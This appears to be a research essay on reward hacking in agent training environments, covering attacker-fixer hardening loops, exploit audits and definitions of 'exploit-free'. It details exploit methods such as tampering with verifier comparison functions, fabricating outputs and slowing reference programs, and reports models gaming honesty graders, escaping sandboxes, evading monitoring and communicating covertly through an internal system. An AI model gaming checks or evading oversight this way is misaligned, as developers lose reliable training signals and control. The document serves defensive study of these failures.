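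Hints and source code add knowledge. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for graphics-processor programs that run faster than a reference program. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An attacker that had read the verifier's code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and got a reported speedup of more than 93,000 times. Attackers with the code used this exploit twice, while attackers without the code never used it in 49 attempts. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent could have had the same idea by thinking about the scoring formula. Zero out of 49 is also consistent with a rate of up to about 6%, and an exploit used at that rate would be common in a training run.

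The results also depend on the attacker's ability. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks. With the same prompt and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average over three runs, and for 71% with the three runs combined.

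Both attackers saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, with a label saying that the exploit must not be this fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. One reason is that it often wrote the correct fix by mistake, which accounted for 31% of its accepted "exploits". (Some of the patches behind the higher rates may be harmless. With the excerpt, only 21.8% of tasks had a patch that differed from the reference on an input the bug report mentions.)

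### An audit of 1,860 tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these audits, covering 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. These include Terminal Bench, which developers widely use to compare models, and SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were instructed to cheat but could not see the verifier's code.

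The attackers produced 3,632 hacks across 409 tasks (22% of the total). A language model classified each accepted attempt as a hack or an honest solution. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false positives.

The number of hackable tasks is uncertain. Bercovich and colleagues counted 331 in April 2026 and Zhong and colleagues counted 323 in June, both also from 3,632 hacks. The June and October papers both count 238 for SETA, but the count for the Terminal Bench family rose from 85 to 171. Within that family, Terminal Bench 2.0 went from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase, so it is safer to put the hackable share at roughly 17 to 22%. More attempts or a look at the verifier's code would probably have raised that share.

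In 2,243 of the hacks, the submission passed every test but contained no real logic. Other attackers fabricated the expected output, read the answers or replaced programs that the verifier relied on. One task was to write a script that identifies failing disks from their diagnostic data. The attacker's script didn't use the data and instead classified each disk by its file name, which revealed the answer.

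Many tasks had several exploits. For example, in one SETA task, the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display, and by replacing the program that lists the available sizes. An auditor who stopped after fixing one exploit would have left the other two.

### Attack, repair and check

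Zeng and colleagues therefore alternate attacks and repairs. They first move the verifier out of the agent's workspace, where the agent could tamper with it. Their system runs the reference solution, records which files change and makes a list of files to copy into a clean sandbox, where the verifier runs. The agent can then affect the verifier only through the files on that list.

Up to 15 rounds follow. In each round, an attacker gets three attempts, with read-only access to the current verifier code and the list of files. If an attempt succeeds, another agent, the *fixer*, tries to block the exploit by changing the verifier, the workspace or the list. The next round's attacker works against the repaired version. The loop runs on fairly weak models (GPT-5.6 Luna for Terminal Bench and SETA, GPT-5.6 Terra for KernelBench) because the researchers wanted to know whether current models could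 protect environments against stronger ones. The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task.

One task is to fix a function in the astronomy library Astropy. The attacker first replaced the verifier's tests with its own. When the fixer blocked this, the attacker disabled the function that compares answers, and then tampered with the fixer's replacement for that function. Later attackers still got past the repaired verifier by fabricating answers to the test cases, skipping tests or ending them early.

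A fixer can also stop an exploit by making the verifier reject nearly everything, so the system accepts a repair only if it passes three checks. A reviewing model looks for tests that the fixer has weakened or hidden. The verifier must still accept every honest solution collected so far, and a new agent must solve the task without seeing the verifier or the reference solution. In an image-classification task, a repaired verifier accepted all 11 earlier solutions but rejected a new one, because the repair had removed from the list a file that the new solution needed. The fixer put the file back and kept its other changes.

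Claude Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts at the Terminal Bench tasks fell from 93.1% to 71.2% without these checks, but only to 91.2% with them. Rajan's results suggest that it is important to run solutions instead of just asking a model about the repair. In a different repair loop, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference fix. A language-model judge declared seven hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of the repairs.

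### What the unaided attacker no longer finds

Zeng and colleagues tested the environments with three stronger models, giving each model three attempts per task under each of three conditions. In the *unaided* condition, the attacker had only the instruction to cheat. In the second, it also had descriptions of seven or eight known exploits. In the third, it had the verifier's code and the list of files but no descriptions. The table gives Claude Opus 5's attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it earned the reward by an exploit.

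| Environments | Help beyond the instruction | Original, % | After separation, % | After repairs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | None | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | Known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | Verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| SETA, 155 tasks | None | 90.1 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| SETA, 155 tasks | Known exploits | 98.7 | 39.1 | 15.9 |
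| SETA, 155 tasks | Verifier's code | 98.9 | 95.1 | 74.2 |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | None | 93.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Known exploits | 67.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Verifier's code | 98.1 | 92.5 | 81.1 |

The Terminal Bench tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so the high starting rates don't describe typical tasks.

On KernelBench, the unaided attacker, Opus 5, failed in all 159 attempts after the repairs. With the verifier's code, the same model succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and hacked 47 of the 53 tasks at least once. It had the skill to carry out these exploits but lacked the knowledge that the code provided. An auditor who had run only the unaided attacker would have found no exploits, even though nearly all the environments still had them.

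The unaided rate also barely changed in the later rounds, even though repairs continued. On Terminal Bench, it was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen, a difference of about three attempts out of 306. Over the same ten rounds, the rate with the verifier's code fell from 72.9% to 63.1%. The later rounds were still closing exploits, but mostly ones the unaided attacker hadn't been finding. The rate with the code was still falling when the loop ended, so more rounds would probably have closed more exploits.

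Giving the code to the weaker attacker inside the loop also improved the defense against unaided attackers. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it, Opus 5's final unaided success rate on Terminal Bench was 25.8% instead of 12.1%. They also collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made one repair for all of them, with the same checks on honest solutions. After this repair, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. But the single repair cost about a sixth as much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repeated rounds.

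Hints raised Opus 5's success on the original Terminal Bench tasks, but after separation the attacker with hints did worse than the one without. All eight hints involved interfering with the programs that run the tests, which separation makes much harder. The hints may have led the attacker to use its attempts on exploits that no longer worked. Because more information can lower an attacker's success rate, auditors shouldn't treat any one attacker's rate as an upper limit.

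A policy in training can't normally read the verifier's code, but training can reinforce an attempt that passes even if the policy has no information about why it passed. A long run might therefore reach some of the exploits that Opus 5 found by reading the code, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

Lowering the unaided rate is still useful. Suppose a policy tries to cheat in one rollout in 1,000, and then succeeds as often as the unaided Opus 5. With 25,000 rollouts per step on the Terminal Bench tasks, hardening would cut the number of hacks from about 17 per step to three. Under the 1/p law for rare exploits, a takeover would take about six times as long. This estimate is rough because the exploits differ from task to task. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Thaman, in the earlier hardening experiment, trained a policy in the hardened environments.

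### Three failed attempts

Before hardening, unaided Opus 5 hacked 295 tasks across the three collections. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. This is good evidence of improvement overall, but weak evidence about any particular task. When all three attempts at a task fail, the 95% upper bound on Opus 5's success rate for that task is still about 63%.

The other tasks give some reason to think the true rate is usually lower than that. On the Terminal Bench tasks that Opus 5 hacked at least once when it had the verifier's code, it succeeded in about 88% of its attempts, so most tasks seem to be either easy for this attacker or resistant to it, with few in between. But three failures are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1%, since an attacker with a 1% rate would fail all three times 97% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% would require about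 300 failed attempts at the same task.

The loop uses the same number of attempts to decide when to stop. In one KernelBench task, the loop made five repairs. The attacker then failed three times, and the system labelled the environment "robust". Opus 5 later found another exploit, which moved the real computation to a part of the computer that the verifier wasn't timing. Zeng and colleagues say the label is specific to the attacker in the loop and its search budget.

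### The earlier study without the verifier's code

Zhong and colleagues' June 2026 study used an earlier version of the loop, with Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer. On a KernelBench task, the loop reduced the unaided attack success rate from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits also fell to 0%. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini's unaided success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, but its success rate with hints fell only from about 50% to 39%.

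In this study, the attacker inside the loop could read the verifier's code, but the attackers in the final test could not. The zeros on KernelBench call for caution because the October study also reached 0.0% for an unaided attacker, yet an attacker with the code could still find exploits. In the June study, the researchers also generated the KernelBench test attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the verifier, so the attackers could not adapt to the repairs.

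A weak, unaided attacker can stop finding exploits in an environment that a stronger model can still exploit. In a June comparison, Zhong and colleagues ran a version of the loop in which the attacker couldn't see the code and fixers didn't share repairs between tasks. The loop stopped after two rounds, when the attacker found no more exploits, but Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its unaided attempts, the same rate as with no repairs. When the weak attacker could see the code, again without shared repairs, Opus's success rate fell to 0%.

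The KernelBench loop also broke the task for honest agents. To save time, the researchers checked each repair only against the reference solution, which didn't submit its program in the standard way. The check therefore missed that the fixer had blocked the standard way, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from at least 90% to 0% for both test models. An extra repair restored it. On Terminal Bench, where a model did try to solve each repaired task, Gemini's success rate on honest attempts still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%.

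Some tasks have no adequate verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but secure erasure and ordinary deletion look the same inside the sandbox. Blocking the exploit would require changing the infrastructure around the task.

Zhong and colleagues argue that missed exploits matter less if the attacker and the policy come from the same generation of models, because the two are likely to think of the same exploits. This is plausible for deliberate cheating but less convincing for exploits that begin as mistakes, because an attacker told to cheat may not make the same mistakes. Many of the early hacks in EleutherAI's experiment began this way. Examining work that the tests accepted can find exploits that an attacker misses. Rajan examined 873 of a coding agent's patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix,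 and a reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. Some of the 60 checked for the tests' exact inputs, while others left out part of the required behaviour.

### An attacker that stays close to the policy

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a separate paper from their PRIME study, train the attacker instead of giving it instructions. It starts as a copy of the model they intend to train and learns by reinforcement learning to exploit a reward model, a language model that scores responses. At the same time, a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The attacker maximises

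$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here R is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The penalty affects which exploits the attacker finds. If the attacker always gives one response, and the starting model gives it with probability p, the penalty is β log(1/p). With the paper's β of 0.1, this is about 0.7 when p is one in 1,000 and 1.4 when p is one in a million. The rarer exploit must therefore earn at least 0.7 more in reward and auditor score for training to favour it. Beigi and colleagues include the penalty to prevent degenerate text, but it also biases the search towards exploits the starting model is more likely to produce, a bias that is absent when an attacker finds exploits by reading the verifier's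 code.

They then train a new policy and reduce its reward whenever the auditor suspects an exploit. In their coding tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gamed the tests in 3.8% of cases before reinforcement learning and 56.9% after ordinary training. With the auditor, the rate was 18.4% and the model solved slightly more problems. Retraining the reward model on the attacker's exploits without the auditor gave a rate of 32.3%. Unlike the two repair studies, this experiment tests the defence by training a policy against it.

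Beigi and colleagues also tried halving the penalty on the attacker, which let it move further from the starting model. This made the final defence worse, with gaming at 22.8%. Doubling the penalty made little difference, with gaming at 18.8%. These results suggest that exploits near the starting model were the most useful for training the auditor. However, the new policy also trained with a KL penalty, which favours nearby exploits, and gaming was already fairly common at the start, so the finding may not hold for exploits that are rare at first and become dominant late in a long run. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, so it doesn't apply directly to test programs.

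### Reviewing environments at Anthropic

A company that trains large models has to search thousands of environments for reward exploits, and its teams keep adding more environments. Anthropic has been building tools to detect hacking in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the model's tendency to hack only late in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during a run. They did not prevent Mythos Preview from hacking in February 2026, when it started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty.

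By spring, flaws were arriving faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them, partly because a person had to decide on every environment that the automated review flagged. The environments flagged during the April freeze made up more than 10% of the production mix. Their owners had to fix them and reviewers had to certify them again before they could return to training. Not all of these environments had exploits, so we can't compare the 10% with the 22% in the audit of public tasks.

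Human reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged flaws as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove bad environments.

Anthropic also recommends giving the attacker extra help when testing sandboxes. Before a cybersecurity evaluation, it asks outside evaluators to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It advises them to do this at length, because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs, and the model could find a way out in any of them.

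The experiment on 80 hackable environments shows what may happen when such flaws stay in training. In the simulated tests, another language model stood in for the computer systems. The trained model, one of Anthropic's Opus class, broke out of its sandbox, repeatedly tried to evade monitoring so that it could cheat, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that the training caused the change, though every environment in this experiment was hackable, and an ordinary production mix would contain a much smaller share of them.

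Models had hacked some of the 80 environments in real runs, while reviewers had only found others to be hackable. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of environments in each group or how often the trained model hacked in each. If the model never used an exploit that a reviewer had found, that environment may have contributed nothing to the misbehaviour. Training one model on each group and counting the hacks would show how much misbehaviour comes from environments whose exploits were known only from review.

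## What "exploit-free" should mean

A developer who calls an environment "exploit-free" could mean that no exploit exists, or only that the model in training won't find one.

### Four definitions

Let p(π) be the probability that a rollout from policy π earns the reward without doing the task.

The *absolute* definition requires that no possible behaviour earns the reward dishonestly. The closest published concept is unhackability over the set of all policies, from Skalse and colleagues. If both the verifier and the true reward give either one or zero, their theorem implies that the only useful unhackable verifier accepts every correct attempt and nothing else. The absolute definition is slightly weaker, because it lets the verifier reject some correct work. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answer A but rejects correct answer B. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 1 but gets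 0 from the verifier. A policy that gives A half the time and nonsense otherwise averages 0.5 on both. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the verifier is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition even though it has no exploit.

The *whole-run* definition limits the expected number of exploits in a training run. If the run has T steps of n rollouts each, and π_t is the policy at step t, the requirement is

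$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} n\,p(\pi_t)\right] \le L$$

for some chosen limit L. We formulate this definition here, but its parts are not new. Skalse and colleagues suggested weighting hackability by the probability of meeting the policies concerned, and EleutherAI compares the hack rate with the number of rollouts in a run.

The *nearby-policy* definition requires that no policy within a fixed divergence of the starting policy exploits the reward often, for example in half of its rollouts. This definition is also ours. It draws on Skalse and colleagues, who advise limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, and on Laidlaw and colleagues, who use the base policy as a reference point.

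The *attacker* definition requires that a named attacker, given stated information and a stated number of attempts, fails to earn the reward through an exploit. It comes from practice. Zeng and colleagues report results in this form, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes repeated screening by an attacking agent before training.

### One environment, two policies

Suppose a coding environment has exactly three exploits. The agent can write code that works only on the tested inputs (special-casing), copy the published fix from the project's history (copying), or alter the function that compares its answers with the expected ones (tampering). The verifier always accepts all three. The developer trains its current policy in this environment for 1,000 steps of 1,024 rollouts, and later trains a stronger successor the same way.

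| Exploit | Rate today | Expected uses in the run | Successor's rate | Expected uses in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | 10⁻² | 10,240 | 0.2 | 204,800 |
| Copying | 10⁻⁵ | 10.2 | 10⁻³ | 1,024 |
| Tampering | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.02 |

These counts are calculated with each rate fixed at its starting value, so they are too low if training reinforces an exploit. In the earlier comparison of growth laws, with GRPO in groups of 16, an exploit that started at 0.1% took 470 steps to reach half of the rollouts. If copying grew like that in the successor's run, it would appear in at least half of the rollouts for the last 530 steps, and the expected count would be more than 270,000 instead of 1,024. Under today's policy, the same law would raise copying by only about 2% over the whole run, so the count based on the starting rate would be nearly right.

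The developer can repair the environment in two stages, first blocking special-casing and then also blocking copying. If the limit L is one expected exploit, only the version with both repairs passes for today's policy, and it narrowly fails for the successor. If L is 100, the version with one repair passes only for today's policy, while the version with both repairs passes for both policies.

### How far a policy must move

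The nearby-policy definition needs a measure of distance, usually the KL divergence, which is also used in the KL penalty. To compute it, we take rollouts from the new policy, divide each one's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in *nats*.

Suppose an exploit starts with probability p and training raises it to one half. The cheapest way to do this is to make all exploiting rollouts more likely by the same factor and all others less likely by the same factor. Half of the new policy's rollouts are then 1/(2p) times as likely as before, and the other half are about half as likely. The divergence is therefore

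$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{p} - \ln 2$$

when p is small. This is 6.2 nats for an exploit at 10⁻⁶ and 9.7 nats for one at 10⁻⁹, so making an exploit a thousand times rarer adds only 3.5 nats. Under today's policy, special-casing needs 1.6 nats, copying 5.1 and tampering 9.7. Under the successor, they need 0.2, 2.8 and 6.2.

The next table gives the verdicts for all four definitions. For the attacker definition, suppose the attacker gets three attempts and finds special-casing or copying easily, but finds tampering in only 1% of attempts without the verifier's code and in 60% with it. Where a cell contains two verdicts, the first is for today's policy and the second for the successor.

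| Definition | No repairs | One repair | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | fails | fails | fails |
| Whole run, limit of 1 | fails, fails | fails, fails | passes, fails |
| Whole run, limit of 100 | fails, fails | passes, fails | passes, passes |
| Nearby policies, within 8 nats | fails, fails | fails, fails | passes, fails |
| Nearby policies, within 4 nats | fails, fails | passes, fails | passes, passes |
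| Attacker without the code | fails | fails | passes (97% of the time) |
| Attacker with the code | fails | fails | fails (94% of the time) |

The absolute verdict doesn't change when the successor arrives because the absolute definition doesn't refer to a policy. The attacker verdict doesn't change either, because it records the result of a test on a particular attacker. That record remains true even when it provides little information about the policy now in training.

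### What a divergence limit leaves open

A limit per token or per turn can add up to a large limit for a whole rollout. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which a coding agent's attempts grew from an average of 50 turns to 130. If a developer allowed 0.08 nats per turn, a 50-turn attempt could move 4 nats from the starting policy, and a 130-turn attempt could move 10.4. Four nats isn't enough to bring copying to half of today's rollouts, but 10.4 is enough even for tampering.

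A KL penalty doesn't set a fixed distance either. If training finds the best policy for the penalised reward, it multiplies each rollout's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an exploit with a starting probability of 10⁻⁶ gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. The exploit then ends up in 2% of rollouts if β is 0.1, and in 99.8% if β is 0.05.

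Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that, unless the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference also prevents it from becoming much better at the task. The calculation above shows why. Raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to one half also takes 6.2 nats, so a limit strict enough to rule out the successor's tampering also rules out equally rare correct solutions.

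Other measures of distance depend differently on how rare an exploit is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of rollouts. A limit of 0.1 on this distance lets an exploit's probability rise to about 10% whether it starts at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their penalty, depends strongly on rarity. Raising an exploit's probability from p to one half requires a divergence of about 1/(4p), which is 250,000 at 10⁻⁶ and 250 million at 10⁻⁹. This makes χ² a better fit for a definition that relies on rarity, but limiting it also restricts rare correct solutions more tightly.

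There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a starting policy makes every dangerous behaviour extremely rare. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an ideal predictor that has learned to imitate trusted people. It considers every computable hypothesis about how those people behave, each expressed as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis, another makes identical predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts the actions that maximise reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so their relative weight depends only on how much longer the second program is. With 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the first's weight, and with 30 extra bits, at least about a billionth.

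A policy can therefore reach near-maximum reward while staying within a moderate KL divergence of the predictor, even if the people the predictor imitates would never behave that way. More data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Real language models only approximate this predictor, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. But they found that Mixtral also tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability, and that an agent they trained with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral exploited this.

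### The case for a relative definition

A few tasks can meet the absolute definition. If the task is to find two factors of a large number, the verifier can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. Any answer that passes is correct, as long as the agent can't interfere with the multiplication. Most tasks have no such check. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

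Sometimes the agent also needs the access that makes an exploit possible. Cao and colleagues trained their agent on bugs from public software projects and removed the links and later history that would have revealed the published fixes. An agent with network access could still download those fixes, but the researchers judged it unreasonable to disable the network because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. A developer who insisted on the absolute definition would have to drop these tasks or make them less realistic.

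The absolute definition also doesn't measure progress. In the invented environment, the two repairs reduce the total rate of exploits under today's policy from about one in 100 to one in a billion, but the environment fails the absolute definition both before and after. A developer with thousands of environments to repair needs to distinguish an environment with the first rate from one with the second.

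The main positive argument, from EleutherAI, is that a run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks if the hack rate is many orders of magnitude below one hack per run. The chance that a run contains at least one exploit can't exceed the expected number of exploits. With both repairs, today's expected number is 0.001, so there is at most a 0.1% chance that the run ever samples tampering. If the run never samples tampering, training can't directly reinforce it.

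To bound the chance of a first exploit, we need only the exploit rates of the policies that come before it. We can ignore the runaway growth that follows once training rewards an exploit. Measuring only the starting policy isn't enough, though, because training may change the policy a great deal before the first exploit.

An absolute verdict also leaves out differences between policies. Hu and colleagues put four models through the same preparation and reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B came to favour the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B came to favour the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned the early exit later and used it less. The environment had the same exploits for all four models, so no one could have predicted from a list of them alone which exploit each model would use.

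Prime Intellect argues from its experiments that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how the designer specified the reward. This supports a relative definition of "exploit-free", although Prime Intellect also makes one of the main arguments against relying on rarity.

### The case against it

A relative verdict can stop being true even if the environment doesn't change. Cao and colleagues saw something close to this within one run. Their standard protections were in place from the start, but in later stages the agent began to reconnect its copy of a project to GitHub, or to download the history again with ordinary command-line tools. They report that these exploits appeared as the model became more capable. The routes had been open all along, so the environment could have passed a test with the early policy even though the later policy hacked it.

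It is harder to predict how often verdicts will expire, because stronger models don't always hack more. Rogero reviews several comparisons and finds mixed results. In an analysis by the company Cursor, more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same pattern, except for Claude models, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models hacked less. Rogero also finds that hacks have become more sophisticated. A successor may therefore use common exploits less and still be the first to reach a difficult one, so an old verdict can expire even if the overall rate of hacking falls.

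Exploit rates can also change greatly within a single run. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the measured exploit rate rose about 2,100-fold from the first checkpoint to the last, although rates may not change as quickly in an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

Prime Intellect objects that rarity only delays hacking. Its data stop at a rate of about one in 600, and the objection is weaker for a run of fixed length, since an exploit that would need 450,000 steps to take over doesn't matter much in a run of 1,000 steps. The objection is stronger for a developer who keeps using the same environments, because each new model may start from an earlier one that has already become better at the steps an exploit requires. In the invented environment, tampering would take about 1,000 runs to appear at today's rate, but it is likely within one or two runs with the successor.

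A policy may also hold back behaviour during training or testing, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Exploration Hacking*.

A mistaken verdict can be harmful and hard to notice. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) give more detail on the model that Anthropic trained on its 80 hackable environments. The model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or an opportunity to earn reward through misconduct, and they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task. They say that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem. A developer who looks only at the finished model may therefore not find out that a relative verdict was wrong.

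### Safety margins

The simplest reply is to require more than the definition does. From today's policy to its successor, special-casing becomes 20 times as common, copying 100 times and tampering 1,000 times. To keep the successor below one expected use of tampering, a developer would have to keep today's expected number below 0.001. The version with both repairs is slightly above that limit, at 0.001024.

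The margin is hard to verify. To show that the expected number of exploits is below one, a developer would need about three clean rollouts for every rollout in the run, or 3.1 million in total. A thousandfold margin raises this to 3.1 billion. Importance sampling could in principle reduce the number of rollouts needed, but EleutherAI concludes that the method's estimates can't yet certify a run on their own, and a margin of 1,000 wouldn't cover their largest errors.

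It is also unclear how large the margin should be, because we would have to predict how much a future policy will raise an exploit's rate. The rarest exploits may need the largest margins. A common exploit can become at most a few times more common before it appears in every rollout, whereas a rare one may be rare only because the policy lacks one skill that the next policy will have. So a margin helps with ordinary measurement error and modest improvement, but it protects poorly against a new ability.

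### Attackers stronger than the policy

Suppose the policy tries an exploit in at most one of every 1,000 rollouts, while an attacker tries it every time and is at least as likely to succeed on each try. The expected number of exploits in the run is then below one if the attacker's success rate is below one in 1,024. About 3,100 failed attacks would establish this with 95% confidence. Sampling from the policy instead would take about 3.1 million rollouts with no exploits.

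Even 3,100 attempts is about a thousand times the number that Zeng and colleagues made on each task under each condition. The calculation also fails if training makes the policy try more often. If the policy tried in every rollout, the thousandfold advantage would disappear, so the attacker definition alone doesn't guarantee a low count over the whole run.

Whether an environment counts as exploit-free depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Of the 102 command-line environments that Zeng and colleagues hardened, 84 withstood three exploit attempts by Claude Opus 5 with no extra help, and 95 withstood three attempts when it had descriptions of known exploits. Only 29 withstood three attempts when it could read the verifier's code. A developer could truthfully call any of these three groups exploit-free under the attacker definition, but only the attacker that could read the verifier's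 code had a clear advantage over a policy in training.

A good audit should also use several models as attackers and give each of them the verifier's code. The model that looks weakest by one measure can still find an exploit that the others miss. After hardening, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all their unaided attempts on the 53 KernelBench tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked one of the tasks in all three of its attempts. When all three models could read the verifier's code, Gemini had the lowest success rate, at 44.0%, compared with 62.9% for Sol and 81.1% for Opus 5.

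Attackers are the most useful of the three replies for deliberate exploits, because they test for abilities the policy may acquire later. They are less useful for exploits that begin as honest mistakes, which an agent told to cheat may never make. Qi and colleagues recommend combining attacks on environments with monitoring of what models do in training. They also recommend *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that what it learns from any remaining hacks is less harmful.

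### Testing again at each checkpoint

Renewed testing deals most directly with verdicts that expire. Part of it needs only the rollouts that training already produces. An auditor can keep a running tally of rewarded exploits and pause the run when the tally approaches L. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, each exploit that took over had already been rewarded at least 234 times by the time the takeover was evident. A complete tally with a limit of 100 would have given a warning before each of those takeovers. If the detector caught only half of the exploits, the limit would have to be 50.

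The tally should count only exploits that earn a reward. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that detected hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout its final training runs. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean up to 500 hacks per step, far above any limit considered here. But for many of its coding tasks, a grading agent also looked for answers that came from a leak or an outside source, and set their reward to zero when it could confirm this. A hack that gets no reward uses up a rollout without strengthening the exploit. The reported share can't include the hacks that the detector misses, which matter most.

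Developers also have to fix the exploits that testing finds, and sometimes return to an earlier version of the policy. When Anthropic found hacking in its February run, it went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour and changed the environments before resuming. Fixing the environments alone would have left it with a policy that had already learned to hack. Cao and colleagues instead blocked commands that combined a project's web address with a download tool. After checking rollouts by hand, they reported that this effectively eliminated the hacking.

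Repairing an environment doesn't necessarily make an earlier "exploit-free" verdict valid again. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting an internal system for managing software, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed after a crash in early July 2026, revoked their access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. Auditors therefore need to attack the repaired environment again, using the current policy as well as their usual attackers.

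Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing their loop of attacks and repairs as the policy improves, but they haven't yet tested this during training. Continuing the loop would be slower and more expensive than hardening each environment once. Tests can also miss the problem even when developers are looking for it. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of the severe misalignment behind that summer's cybersecurity incidents.

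The four definitions are most useful together. The whole-run count is closest to what a developer wants to know, attacks provide evidence about it before training, and the tally checks it during the run. A divergence limit can help decide when the evidence is too old, as long as it applies to whole rollouts. For a real environment, whose exploits nobody can list in full, a label might read: "No exploit in 3,100 attempts by each of three named models with the verifier's code; valid for 1,024,000 rollouts from this checkpoint, while the tally stays below 100." The invented environment couldn't carry this label until the developer had also closed tampering, which an attacker with the code finds in 60% of its attempts. A developer would have to renew the label before training a stronger model, even if the environment hadn't changed.
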